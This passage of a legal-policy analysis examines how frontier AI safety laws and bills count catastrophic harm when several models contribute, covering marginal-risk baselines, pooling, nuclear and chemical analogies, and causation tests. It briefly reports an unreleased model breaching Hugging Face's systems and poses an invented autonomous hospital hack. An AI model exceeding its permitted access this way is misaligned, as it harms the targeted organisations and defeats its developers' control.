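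The second baseline changes with what other developers release, and it affects the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model has crossed a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

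OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had determined that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases, training that had been paused, and a model held back from release. OpenAI said the delays were needed to meet its own safety standards.

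California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and OpenAI uses a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for this purpose. For biological and chemical weapons, it keeps the 2021 comparison and places a model in the lowest tier if the model offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The lowest cyber tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", a broader phrase that could include a downloadable model. A large developer can be penalized for departing from its framework, so OpenAI's 2021 baseline has legal weight in California even though the statute names no year.

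Neither of OpenAI's frameworks counts only the harm a model adds to what existing models could do when applying the statutory threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns much larger harms: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework describes a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and it does not subtract what other models could have done.

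### What the public-information exclusion leaves out

SB 53 allows a model to be compared with only some existing sources of information. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook or scientific paper, but not information available only from another chatbot.

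The restriction is stricter because it uses the term "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". A foundation model can be any general-purpose model, with no minimum amount of computing. So if C is general-purpose, A's developer can't cite C's answers as a public source, even though C is too small to be a frontier model. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written soon after the governor signed the act, describes the exclusion as covering information accessible without a frontier model. That description would let A's developer rely on C, so a company that used it in its risk assessments could exclude too much.

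If someone asks C for dangerous instructions and posts the answer on a public website, a developer could get around the restriction by arguing that the website is a source other than a foundation model. On this argument, the exclusion refers to where people can find information, not to who or what wrote it. The state could reply that the model remains the real source. "Source" can be read either way, and the difference will matter more as more of the web consists of generated text.

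The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that breaks into a hospital network without supervision is taking an action, so the exclusion doesn't cover its conduct, even if another model could have done the same. In the invented attack, a developer who wanted to count only what its model added to the capabilities of other models would need a different basis, most likely the requirement that its model "materially contribute" to the harm.

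A lawyer for the state would answer that the legislature considered substitutes and accepted only one kind. If legislators had wanted every available alternative to lower the count, they would hardly have excluded other models' answers. This argument is strong for weapons advice, the main case in which information causes the harm. It is weaker for a cyberattack, because an exclusion about information does not necessarily determine how to treat conduct.

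SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, had a different exclusion. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Under the bill's initial rules, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, or one made by expensive fine-tuning of such a model.

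Under SB 1047, then, an answer from a small independent model such as C could have counted as public information. One popular open-weight model below the limits might have kept the same answers from counting against any larger model. SB 53 rules this out, but it is more generous to developers in dropping the requirement that an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. It does require the information to be publicly available in a "substantially similar form", which a developer may find hard to show if its model assembled facts from 40 papers into a working procedure.

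### Two clauses of the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill repeats California's exclusion but changes the weapons clause beside it. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the clause applies only if a model provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon. The bill doesn't define publicly available assistance or specify whether it includes help from another AI model.

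Suppose that help available from a competitor's public chatbot counts as publicly available under the weapons clause. If a model gives an attacker detailed help with a biological weapon that the chatbot would also have given, the clause doesn't apply and there is no need to consult the exclusion. But under the exclusion, information doesn't count as public merely because another foundation model supplies it. The developer would therefore get almost the same exemption through the weapons clause that the exclusion rules out. The words "other than a foundation model" would have little effect, since information matters most in weapons advice.

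Courts usually try to give every clause of a statute some effect, and two readings would do so:

- "Publicly available" could carry the same limit as the exclusion, so that help from another foundation model doesn't count as public. The clauses then fit together, but the drafters wrote the limit into only one of them.
- "Assistance" could mean something different from "information". Correcting a failed laboratory step in conversation is assistance, while a list of ingredients is information. Each clause then has its own subject. The result is odd, because a competitor's model would excuse tailored help, which is more dangerous, but not the bare facts.

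The first reading seems better, though the bill would be clearer if its sponsors repeated the limit. They should also fix a problem of timing, because a model that anyone can use makes its own assistance publicly available on the day it is released. Taken literally, the clause would then exempt the models that reach the most people. Congress can hardly have intended that, so the clause must mean assistance available from somewhere other than the model being assessed. A court that adopts this reading would still have to decide whether a competitor's model counts as another source.

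The bill also defines acceptable mitigation by weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. A developer that counted only the risk its model adds to existing models would need to count only the added benefits too. If five similar models already exist, a sixth may add little danger, but it may also add little benefit. Comparing the small added risk with the full benefits would almost always favour release.

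### The calculation in the invented attack

A adds 20 of the 90 injuries in the invented attack, and B adds 30, so neither developer would have to report harm above the threshold.

If both A and B were removed, only 10 people would have been injured. The two models together therefore account for 80 injuries, but their separate marginal counts add up to 50. Both counts omit the other 30 people because either model could have injured them with C's help, so removing just one model would not have prevented their injuries.

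The gap grows as the models become more alike. In a variant of the example, either A or B alone would have injured all 90 people, and nobody would have been hurt if both had been absent. Without A, B would still have injured 90, and without B, A would have done the same. Each model therefore has a marginal count of zero, even though the attack they carried out injured 90 people. Shapley shares would assign 45 to each. Tort law has special rules for redundant causes of this kind, because comparing the outcome with and without each cause would let every wrongdoer escape liability.

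A single developer that owned both A and B could produce the same result by using each model as the baseline for the other and reporting zero for both. A workable marginal rule would have to exclude all of a developer's own models from the baseline at once.

The calculation also depends on what the attacker would have done without A. A's count of 20 assumes that the attacker would have carried on with B and C. Suppose that a fourth model, D, was as capable as A and just as easy to obtain. Without A, the attacker might have switched to D and still injured 90 people, which would reduce A's count from 20 to zero. D's existence would then excuse A, even though D had no part in the attack. A rule could prevent this by comparing the incident only with the same incident minus one model, ignoring replacements. But real attackers do switch tools, so the rule would lose some of the realism that makes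 marginal risk attractive.

### How baselines drift upward

Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. For example, an attack might be impossible until the first of five developers releases a model that lets an attacker seriously injure 20 people. The other four then release models in turn, each of which lets an attacker seriously injure 20 more people than the best earlier model.

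| Release | Injuries an attacker could cause | Added to the previous release | Added to the original baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

If each developer measures its model against the last release, none of them counts more than 20 injuries, even though attackers end up able to injure 100 people. If they all measure against the original baseline, the third model crosses the threshold. The moving baseline fails even though every developer truthfully reports its own small addition.

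The order of release can matter even when only two models trade places. If B came out when only C existed, it would add 60 injuries and cross the threshold, and A would add 20 later. If A came out before B, A would add exactly 50, one injury short of the threshold, and B would then add 30. Both orders end with the same three models available, but a developer has a catastrophic model only if B comes out first.

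Competition can speed up this drift. A company that expects a rival's release to lower its own model's marginal risk has a reason to let the rival go first, or to delay a safeguard until it knows what the rival will do. Two companies could each cite the other's model as the reason for relaxing their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's limits how far it could follow a careless competitor, but a company can stay slightly ahead of the weakest developer while its own standards decline.

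Fixed baselines such as OpenAI's 2021 tools and Anthropic's 2023 models are a direct remedy, but they become more outdated every year. Eventually almost every new model will exceed them, and crossing the threshold will no longer distinguish an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one. A developer can manage this by using the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and comparing it with current alternatives to decide what to do about it. Anthropic comes close to this by reporting absolute and marginal risk separately.

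### When ignoring substitutes is costly

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reply that a rule that ignores substitutes burdens people without making anyone safer. If a regulator suspends A while D offers the same capability to the same people, attackers move to D. Hospitals that used A to find flaws in their own software lose it, and A's developer loses revenue that might have paid for safety work. If D has weaker monitoring, the suspension could also give investigators fewer chances to notice an attack in progress.

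This reply is persuasive about suspending models or forbidding their release, provided the substitute is as capable and as easy to obtain. Two models with similar scores on general tests may differ greatly in the one skill that an attack needs. A developer that cites a competitor's model as the substitute should therefore have to test that model on the dangerous task itself, after removing any safeguards that attackers could easily remove.

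The reply is much less persuasive about the assessment and reporting duties in the state laws, which remain useful when substitutes exist. An official who learns that five companies' models can all help with the same attack knows more than one who receives five reports of no marginal risk, and might respond by improving hospital security instead of restricting any model. The main drawback of ignoring substitutes when applying these duties is extra paperwork.

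### How long a marginal advantage lasts

Even a large marginal contribution may be temporary. Suppose that B, released in January, lets attackers cause 60 more injuries than they could with C. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appears six months later, B adds nothing from July onward, although it has not changed. The six months are hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to any delay between a closed model and an open-weight model that matches it. The shorter the delay, the sooner the closed model's marginal risk falls to zero, but the harm an attacker could cause does not fall.

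A short delay also makes a published comparison go out of date quickly. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a competitor's release could overturn the analysis in one before the next appears. For a developer whose model is just above a marginal threshold, waiting could be cheaper than adding safeguards, since another company's release would eventually reduce the added harm attributed to its model. Once someone has published a model's weights, copies remain in circulation, so its developer can't reliably lower the baseline of existing models by withdrawing it.

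The date of the comparison could then decide whether a developer has to report. If attackers use B in August, its developer would want to measure what B added that month, which is nothing, while the state would want to use January, when the developer chose to release B and could foresee 60 more injuries. SB 53 has no rule for choosing between the dates, and its definition doesn't call for subtracting what existing models could already do.

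## Pooling harm across models and developers

Subtracting the harm that other models could have done reduces the harm counted against each model. A pooled threshold instead adds up the harm from several models or from several events in a period. The argument for pooling is that the public faces the danger from all models at once, so separate limits for each model can leave a large total uncontrolled.

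In a single incident, pooling often gives the same result as the broad whole-harm count. Under both, the 90 injuries in the invented attack exceed the threshold of 50. The results differ when the harm comes from unrelated events. If A injures 30 people in March and B injures 30 others in June, neither incident passes the threshold, but a limit on the year's combined harm would cover both. The results also differ when twenty models each contribute too little to be material, but the attack would have failed without their combined help. The state acts exclude both kinds of pooling because they require a single incident and a material contribution.

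### How separate risk tolerances add up

Suppose that ten developers each accept a 1 percent chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The probability of no catastrophe in a given year is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent. The probability of at least one is therefore about 9.6 percent, even though every developer has stayed within its own limit. For n developers that each accept a probability p, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

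| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe if each accepts 1% | What each could accept if the total must stay at 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |

The 1 percent is only an illustration, since the state acts give no probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on whether the ten risks are independent. If one shared flaw would cause all ten catastrophes together, that chance stays at 1 percent, but all ten would happen at once. If no two could happen together, it would be exactly 10 percent.

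These figures leave out incidents that need two developers' models. A's developer may test A alone and find that it can't complete an attack, and B's developer may find the same about B. If A can do the steps that B can't, the pair is dangerous, but neither assessment shows this. Ten developers with one model each make 45 pairs. If each pair added an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe that nobody had assessed, the total would rise from 9.6 to about 13.5 percent.

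### A model bill that pools one developer's harm

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a model bill that would pool harm over time and spread responsibility among developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims could claim compensation without proving that a developer was careless or that its model was defective.

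The bill recognises four kinds of catastrophic harm:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims;
- property damage of more than $1 billion in total over any twelve months.

Unlike the state acts, the bill counts deaths and injuries separately, so 99 deaths and 499 injuries would not be enough unless the event also disrupted critical infrastructure.

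The deaths or injuries can come from a single event. They can also accumulate over any twelve months from "one or more AI models", provided the same frontier developer built or controls them all. If a company's chatbots gave wrong medical advice that killed two people a week, the 104 deaths in a year would count as a catastrophe under the bill, but no single incident would come near the threshold in SB 53. A drawback of pooling is that the family of the first person to die can't use the bill until the hundredth death, which may come eleven months later or never.

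The property clause also covers twelve months but doesn't specify that the damage must come from a single developer's models. Read alone, it would let a court add up damage from different companies' models. However, the definition begins with harm caused by "an AI model", which points against adding unrelated models together, and the omission may be an oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, describes all the thresholds as "measured per event or over any 12-month period" and does not mention pooling across companies.

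### Who belongs to a chain of development

The bill connects developers through a "chain of development". This is the sequence of frontier AI developers who worked on "the model or any predecessor model" and so helped to produce either the abilities behind the harm or the setup in which the model was running, its "deployment configuration". The chain includes the developer of a base model from which someone derived the harmful model, including by distillation. It also includes those who materially improved the model's capabilities or released the weights that made the harmful deployment possible. It excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable factfinder to consider it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability.

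Everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A developer that pays can then seek contribution from other responsible developers in proportion to each one's part in causing the harm. The court would consider how far each developer's capability work was a proximate cause, what each added to the deployment configuration, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function; how careful each developer was is not a listed factor.

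Under a separate rule, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights, or from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of the release. Victims can sue for six years after they discovered the injury or reasonably should have. If harm occurs in year four and the victim discovers it in year seven, the victim can sue until year thirteen. The bill doesn't specify whether a developer stays in the chain of development after the five years. A court would probably treat five years as the limit for released weights, since the rule would otherwise have little effect.

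Two unrelated models, A and B, used side by side appear to form no chain, because neither developer worked on the other's model or any predecessor of it. A victim's lawyer could argue that the attackers' setup was a "deployment configuration" to which both developers contributed. But the contribution has to come through work on "the model or any predecessor model", so the lawyer would need "the model" to mean A and B together. The word "sequence" and the bill's examples point against that reading, since they all describe how one model descends from another. If B's developer had trained B on A's outputs, however, A's developer would belong to B's chain. The bill doesn't require A's developer to have agreed to the distillation.

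The bill also exempts integrators that "orchestrate" models, unless they are frontier developers of the model concerned or share management with one. Integrators are the companies most likely to connect two models, because they combine them in a product or an agent. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), instead places deployers and distributors in a model's "value chain" and makes them jointly and severally liable with its developers for harm from a defective model, to the extent that each was a proximate cause. A company that built an agent from A and B would belong to both value chains, but A's and B's developers would still not belong to each other's.

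### The invented attack under the bill

The hypothetical attack seriously injured 90 people and killed nobody. That exceeds the state laws' threshold but is far below the model bill's threshold of 500 injuries. The bill would apply only if the attack also disrupted critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down a region's hospitals.

If it did, A's developer and B's developer would each be strictly liable for the catastrophic harm its own model caused. The bill would not make them jointly liable, because they are not in the same chain. If A's developer paid the victims, it might still ask B's developer for a contribution, since the contribution clause refers to "other responsible developers" without mentioning the chain. But the clause directly follows the rule on joint liability within a chain, so a court could just as easily limit it to chain members. The bill also preserves claims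 under other law, which might let victims hold both companies liable for the same injuries.

C's developer would probably owe nothing under the bill, because C itself would have to be capable of catastrophic harm, and an attacker with C alone injures only 10 people in the example. C's small size would not necessarily rule out liability. The summary describes covered models as ones trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill's text requires only that the developer has carried out at least one training run of that size, so a company with a larger model could also be liable for a small one.

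If attackers strike six times in a year and injure 90 people each time, the pooled total is 540 injuries. If they use A in every attack, its developer passes the 500 threshold on a whole-harm count. On the Shapley shares worked out earlier, A's total would be 210 and B's 270, so neither developer would pass it. The bill doesn't specify which method to use. If the attackers used A in three of the attacks and B in the other three, each developer's total would be 270 even on a whole-harm count, but a company that owned both models would have a total of 540. Liability would therefore depend on who owns the models, even though the victims suffer the same harm. A company could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, because the bill treats businesses under common day-to-day management of AI development as one developer.

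### Nuclear sites with several reactors

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with reactors built next to each other. Engineers use probabilistic safety assessment to estimate how often accidents will happen and how serious they will be. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2023 report *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, 139 of the world's 191 nuclear power sites have more than one reactor. Yet analysts usually assess a single reactor and assume that its neighbours are safe. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage and radioactive releases at three reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Specialists had known for decades that an accident could involve several reactors at one site.

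IAEA safety requirements now call for assessments to consider events that affect several facilities at once and the dangers that each facility poses to the others. Canada went further than general guidance. Akl and Yalaoui, of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), report that after Fukushima the regulator directed a utility to supply a whole-site risk assessment or a method for making one. In 2014, the regulator added a requirement to consider effects across reactors, which the CNSC's *Probabilistic safety assessment* traces to the lessons of the accident. The current rule, *REGDOC-2.4.2, Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Reactor Facilities*, states that "multi-unit impacts, if applicable, shall be included".

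To estimate a four-reactor station's risk, Canadian analysts start with one reactor and sort its possible accidents by how many reactors they involve. They multiply the frequency of single-reactor accidents by four, because any of the four could have one. They multiply the frequency of two-reactor accidents by two, since each accident already appears in two reactors' figures, and count accidents that affect the whole station once. The IAEA report gives sample results for large releases of radioactive caesium, shown here per million years:

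| Cause | One reactor | Station of four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fires inside the plant | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| High winds | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Earthquakes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fires mostly affect one reactor at a time, so a station with four reactors has more than three times the risk of a radioactive release that a single reactor has. A strong earthquake affects all four, so the station's risk is barely higher than a single reactor's, but a release is likely to involve several reactors. Misuse of one company's AI model is like the fire, while a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) is like the earthquake if it works on every company's models.

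In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, a draft report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at an American plant with two reactors. They estimated the site's frequency of core damage by adding the two reactors' frequencies and subtracting the overlap, the frequency of both being damaged together. The overlap was about 10 percent of a single reactor's frequency across all causes, but 90 to 100 percent in the strongest earthquakes. An assessment that treated damage to each reactor as independent would have been roughly right for most accidents but badly wrong for the worst ones. The estimates are for the plant as it was in 2012 and don't reflect later safety improvements.

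Regulators disagree about whether to limit a site's total risk. The United Kingdom sets a site-wide numerical target for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths. Canada requires an assessment of the site's total risk but sets no site-wide goal for large releases. The NRC considered site-wide limits in the early 1980s but rejected them to avoid a "regulatory bias against multi-unit sites", since a reactor with neighbours would have faced stricter requirements than an identical reactor standing alone. After Fukushima, it kept its safety goals for each reactor but ordered plants to be able to handle simultaneous emergencies at every reactor on a site.

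The NRC's objection applies even more strongly to a pooled limit for AI developers. If ten companies shared a 1 percent tolerance equally and an eleventh joined, the first ten would each get a smaller allowance even though they had changed nothing. But people living near a power station face the combined risk of all its reactors, however the regulator writes the limit.

The comparison with nuclear power has two weaknesses. Each of the Canadian sites has one operator, which can inspect all its reactors and correct a shared fault, while A's developer cannot inspect B. The Canadian rule also omits malicious acts from the hazards that operators must assess, although deliberate attacks are central to the AI laws. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate from past records than that of earthquakes, because attackers choose their tools and change them when a defence works.

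### Chemical plants under the Seveso III Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, deals with both single and separate operators. It regulates sites that hold dangerous substances, sets a qualifying quantity for each substance, and treats the whole location under one operator's control as a single "establishment".

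An operator might try to stay outside the rules by keeping slightly less than the limit of many different substances. The European Union prevents this with a summation rule, which applies when no single substance reaches its own limit. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's limit and adds the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

The rules apply if the sum is 1 or more. An operator that holds one toxic substance at 60 percent of its limit and another at 50 percent has a sum of 1.1, so the directive applies.

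A legislature could use the same arithmetic for different kinds of harm. An incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage passes neither threshold in the state AI laws, but it reaches 0.90 of each, for a total of 1.80. A summation rule would therefore treat it as a catastrophe. If the rule were applied to one developer's models, it would work much like the ARCH Act's pooling, since both add up only what a single company controls.

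The directive requires separate operators to share information. It defines a neighbouring establishment as one close enough to another to increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. Authorities must identify the regulated establishments where this could happen, such as a plant where a fire could ignite the tanks next door. The operators must exchange suitable information, account for the overall hazard in their safety plans and cooperate in informing the public. The directive doesn't add one operator's chemicals to its neighbour's, so two plants that each hold 90 percent of a limit both stay below it.

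An AI law on this pattern would leave each developer's threshold unchanged and have a public authority look for dangerous combinations. The authority would need test results from several companies, including for models not yet released. A chemical inspector can use physical distance to narrow the search, but an attacker can combine any two models available online. The authority would therefore have to concentrate on certain abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and test only the models that perform well on them.

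### Objections to pooling

Sharing the cost of harm can weaken each developer's reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent $40 million in expected damages. If it must pay all the damages, the safeguards are worth buying. If five developers split every loss equally, the safeguards save it only $8 million, so it has a financial reason not to buy them.

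The ARCH Act bases contribution on each developer's causal part in the harm rather than splitting the loss equally. This restores much of the incentive if courts can measure those parts and the other developers can pay. A developer whose safeguards make its model less useful to attackers should then bear less of the loss. But a developer that played a large causal part gets no reduction for having taken great care.

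Supporters of strict liability think it would improve incentives overall. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues in a commentary that strict liability makes developers pay for the risks they create, and that without it companies will do too much of a dangerous activity. In separate recommendations to Congress, LawAI favours joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems. Joint liability also gives a base model's developer a reason to care about which companies build on its work, since the developer may have to pay for their mistakes.

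This leads to the objection that a company should not pay for what strangers do. The ARCH Act partly addresses this by keeping unrelated developers out of each other's chains. The objection is most serious for open-weight models. If a hobbyist downloads a model, removes its safeguards and causes a catastrophe, the original developer could have to pay for all of it. The hobbyist would owe nothing under the bill because they are not a frontier AI developer, although other laws may still apply. The original developer also cannot require smaller companies that use its model to cover its losses, because the bill voids such contracts.

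Defenders of the bill can reply that the developer chose to publish the weights, knew that others would modify them and could have tested how easily the safeguards come off. The five-year and reasonable-foreseeability limits also reduce the burden. This reply works for a model's descendants, but it doesn't justify holding A's developer responsible for B, which that developer neither released nor influenced. Pooling unrelated models would be easier to justify for assessment and reporting, where A's developer would only have to consider what an attacker could do with A and B together.

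Antitrust law restricts how competing developers can coordinate to keep their combined risk below a shared limit. They might want to exchange unreleased test results, divide up the permitted risk or agree to delay releases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release fewer or weaker products could violate it even if the companies' motive was safety.

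Legally requiring companies to send information to a regulator avoids much of the problem, because the companies need not agree on anything. The regulator could warn A's developer about a dangerous combination without revealing B's release date. If a state wanted the companies to coordinate directly, its permission might not be enough. American courts protect private anticompetitive conduct under a state programme only when the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the conduct, so state officials would have to review the companies' decisions.

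## What it takes to contribute materially when causes combine

Most of the calculations so far assumed that models A and B each contributed materially to the hypothetical attack. If A did not, the definition of catastrophic risk does not cover A's part in the attack, so its developer need not argue about shares or baselines.

No court or agency has interpreted "materially contribute" in the frontier AI laws, so a lawyer would have to work from the wording of earlier bills and from the tests that courts and regulators use for harms with several causes. Depending on the test, A's developer could have contributed to as few as 20 of the injuries or to all 90.

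### How California arrived at "materially contribute"

Successive versions of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used several causal tests. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the 20 March version, under which a model had "hazardous capabilities" if it could help people cause certain grave harms that were "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

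This was a marginal test with a stricter baseline than companies use. "A covered model" most naturally means any covered model, so the test compared the outcome with a world that had no covered models. A's developer could not have argued that the attacker would have used B instead. Only C would have remained, assuming it performed too poorly to be covered, and an attacker using C alone injures 10 people.

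In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the bill's general comparison test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the old test, the bill might not have covered the robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors explained that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee conceded that the new wording did not deal with online information produced by another advanced AI.

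A developer who says "the attacker could have used B instead" is making the knife argument. California legislators were presented with that argument in 2024 and limited it to information. This is some evidence against interpreting "materially contribute" in SB 53 to allow the argument, but it is indirect because SB 53 was a separate bill from the 2024 one.

The June text of SB 1047 covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model. The final text covered only harms that a model had "caused or materially enabled", and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists this limit among its clarifications. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

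An unsigned summary of the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" or the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. The knife argument would then apply to conduct as well as information. A's developer could answer that the attacker would still have injured 70 people with B and C. The summary cites no case for this prediction, and SB 53 does not use the phrase it was about.

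To enable something is to make it possible. If a model doubles the speed of an attack that was already possible, it has contributed to the result, but whether it enabled the attack is debatable. That question doesn't arise under SB 53's "contribute", which therefore probably covers more than "materially enable" did.

### Whether another model is "other software"

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 1047 also excluded harms from a covered model combined with "other software, including other models", unless the covered model had made a material difference to what the other software could do. SB 53 keeps an exclusion for combinations but drops "including other models". Its exclusion also depends on whether the model contributed to the harm itself, rather than to the other software's ability to cause it.

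The change from ability to harm probably matters more than the missing phrase. Suppose an attacker runs A and B together, each against a different group of hospitals. Because A does nothing to improve B's abilities, SB 1047's exclusion, read literally, could have applied to A even though A had directly injured 48 people. A court would have looked for a way around that result. Under SB 53 it doesn't need one, because the 48 injuries are part of the harm and A contributed to them.

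A lawyer for the state could argue that legislators removed the phrase "other models" on purpose, so that a developer can use the exclusion only when its model was combined with ordinary software, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

The exclusion in SB 53 refers to a frontier model in combination with "other software". The word "other" makes sense only if the frontier model is also software, and if A is software, so is B. SB 1047 also treated models as software, since "including" introduces examples of a category and does not add to it. Courts also tend to give little weight to differences between an enacted statute and an earlier bill that failed, and more to a phrase that legislators strike from the same bill while debating it.

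There is also no official explanation for SB 53's exemption for combined software. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exemptions that legislators had added to satisfy the bill's opponents, it included those for public information, falls in share value and lawful federal activity, but not this one.

The answer usually makes no difference, because the main definition already requires that the developer's conduct "will materially contribute" to the harm. Even without the exclusion, the law does not cover a developer whose model played no material part.

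The exclusion changes the result only when the developer's conduct contributed to the harm but its model did not, because the main definition depends on the developer's conduct and the exclusion depends on the model's role. For example, A's developer might build a powerful hacking tool to test A and store both on a badly protected server. Thieves steal them and run them together, but the tool does nearly all of the damage. The developer arguably contributed to the harm by building the tool and storing it insecurely, but A did not. If the tool is an ordinary program, the exclusion would protect the developer. If the tool is itself an AI model, the exclusion would apply only if "other software" includes models. It probably does, based on the wording, but no court has considered the point.

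### The tests that New York tried and dropped

The New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the first version of the RAISE Act, addressed misuse by a person in more detail. It covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's activities. If the harm came through an intervening human actor, the developer was responsible only if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The bill did not specify a baseline for this comparison. A might make an attack only slightly easier than it would be with just B and C, but far easier than it would be with no AI at all.

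The version that passed in 2025 was more demanding. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a harm inflicted by an intervening human actor counted only if three conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
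- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025), but with agreed amendments that replaced this language with California's definition.

Gluck calls the resulting standard broad. A lawyer for the state could also argue that New York considered the substantial-factor test and chose something easier to satisfy. But the amendments replaced much more than this test, apparently to align the two states' laws, and legislators who copy another state's definition may not have weighed each phrase they drop. The current definition also keeps part of one of the three conditions, since it still requires a "foreseeable" risk.

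The abandoned tests would have helped little when several models were involved, because they applied only to an intervening human. If A passed its output to B with no person in between, the question would have been whether A's developer had "caused or materially enabled" the harm, a phrase the bill left undefined. The 2025 version did require developers to describe how they tested whether a model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk, so its drafters expected developers to think about combinations before release.

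That version already contained the clause that lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" is responsible. The drafters wrote the clause alongside the substantial-factor test, so they can't have designed it to limit the words "materially contribute".

Even without the three conditions, the definition would make it hard for a developer to argue that a criminal's decision to attack breaks the connection between its model and the harm. The weapons clause covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, which implies that somebody else creates or releases it. If that person's choice always broke the connection, the clause would almost never apply.

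### But-for cause

American courts usually begin with the but-for test. The invented attack contains four groups of victims, on the assumption that no injury required both A and B:

| Victims | Who could have injured them |
|---:|---|
| 20 | Nobody without A |
| 30 | Nobody without B |
| 30 | Either A or B, with C's help |
| 10 | C alone |

A is therefore a but-for cause of 20 injuries and B of 30. If neither A nor B can complete an attack without C, then C is a but-for cause of all 90 injuries, although it is not a frontier model.

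These figures come from applying the test to one victim at a time, as a court does when an injured person sues. The AI laws set a threshold for a whole incident, and damages cases don't show how to apply the test to a total. If the relevant harm is "more than 50 injuries", neither A nor B is a but-for cause, since the attack would have injured 70 people without A and 60 without B. If the harm is the 90 injuries that occurred, both are but-for causes, because removing either one would have lowered the total.

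The version that uses "more than 50 injuries" has the strange consequence that A's legal position depends on B's strength, even if A does exactly the same thing. If B were weaker, so that B and C together could injure only 45 people, A would bring the total above the threshold and become a but-for cause.

### California's substantial-factor test

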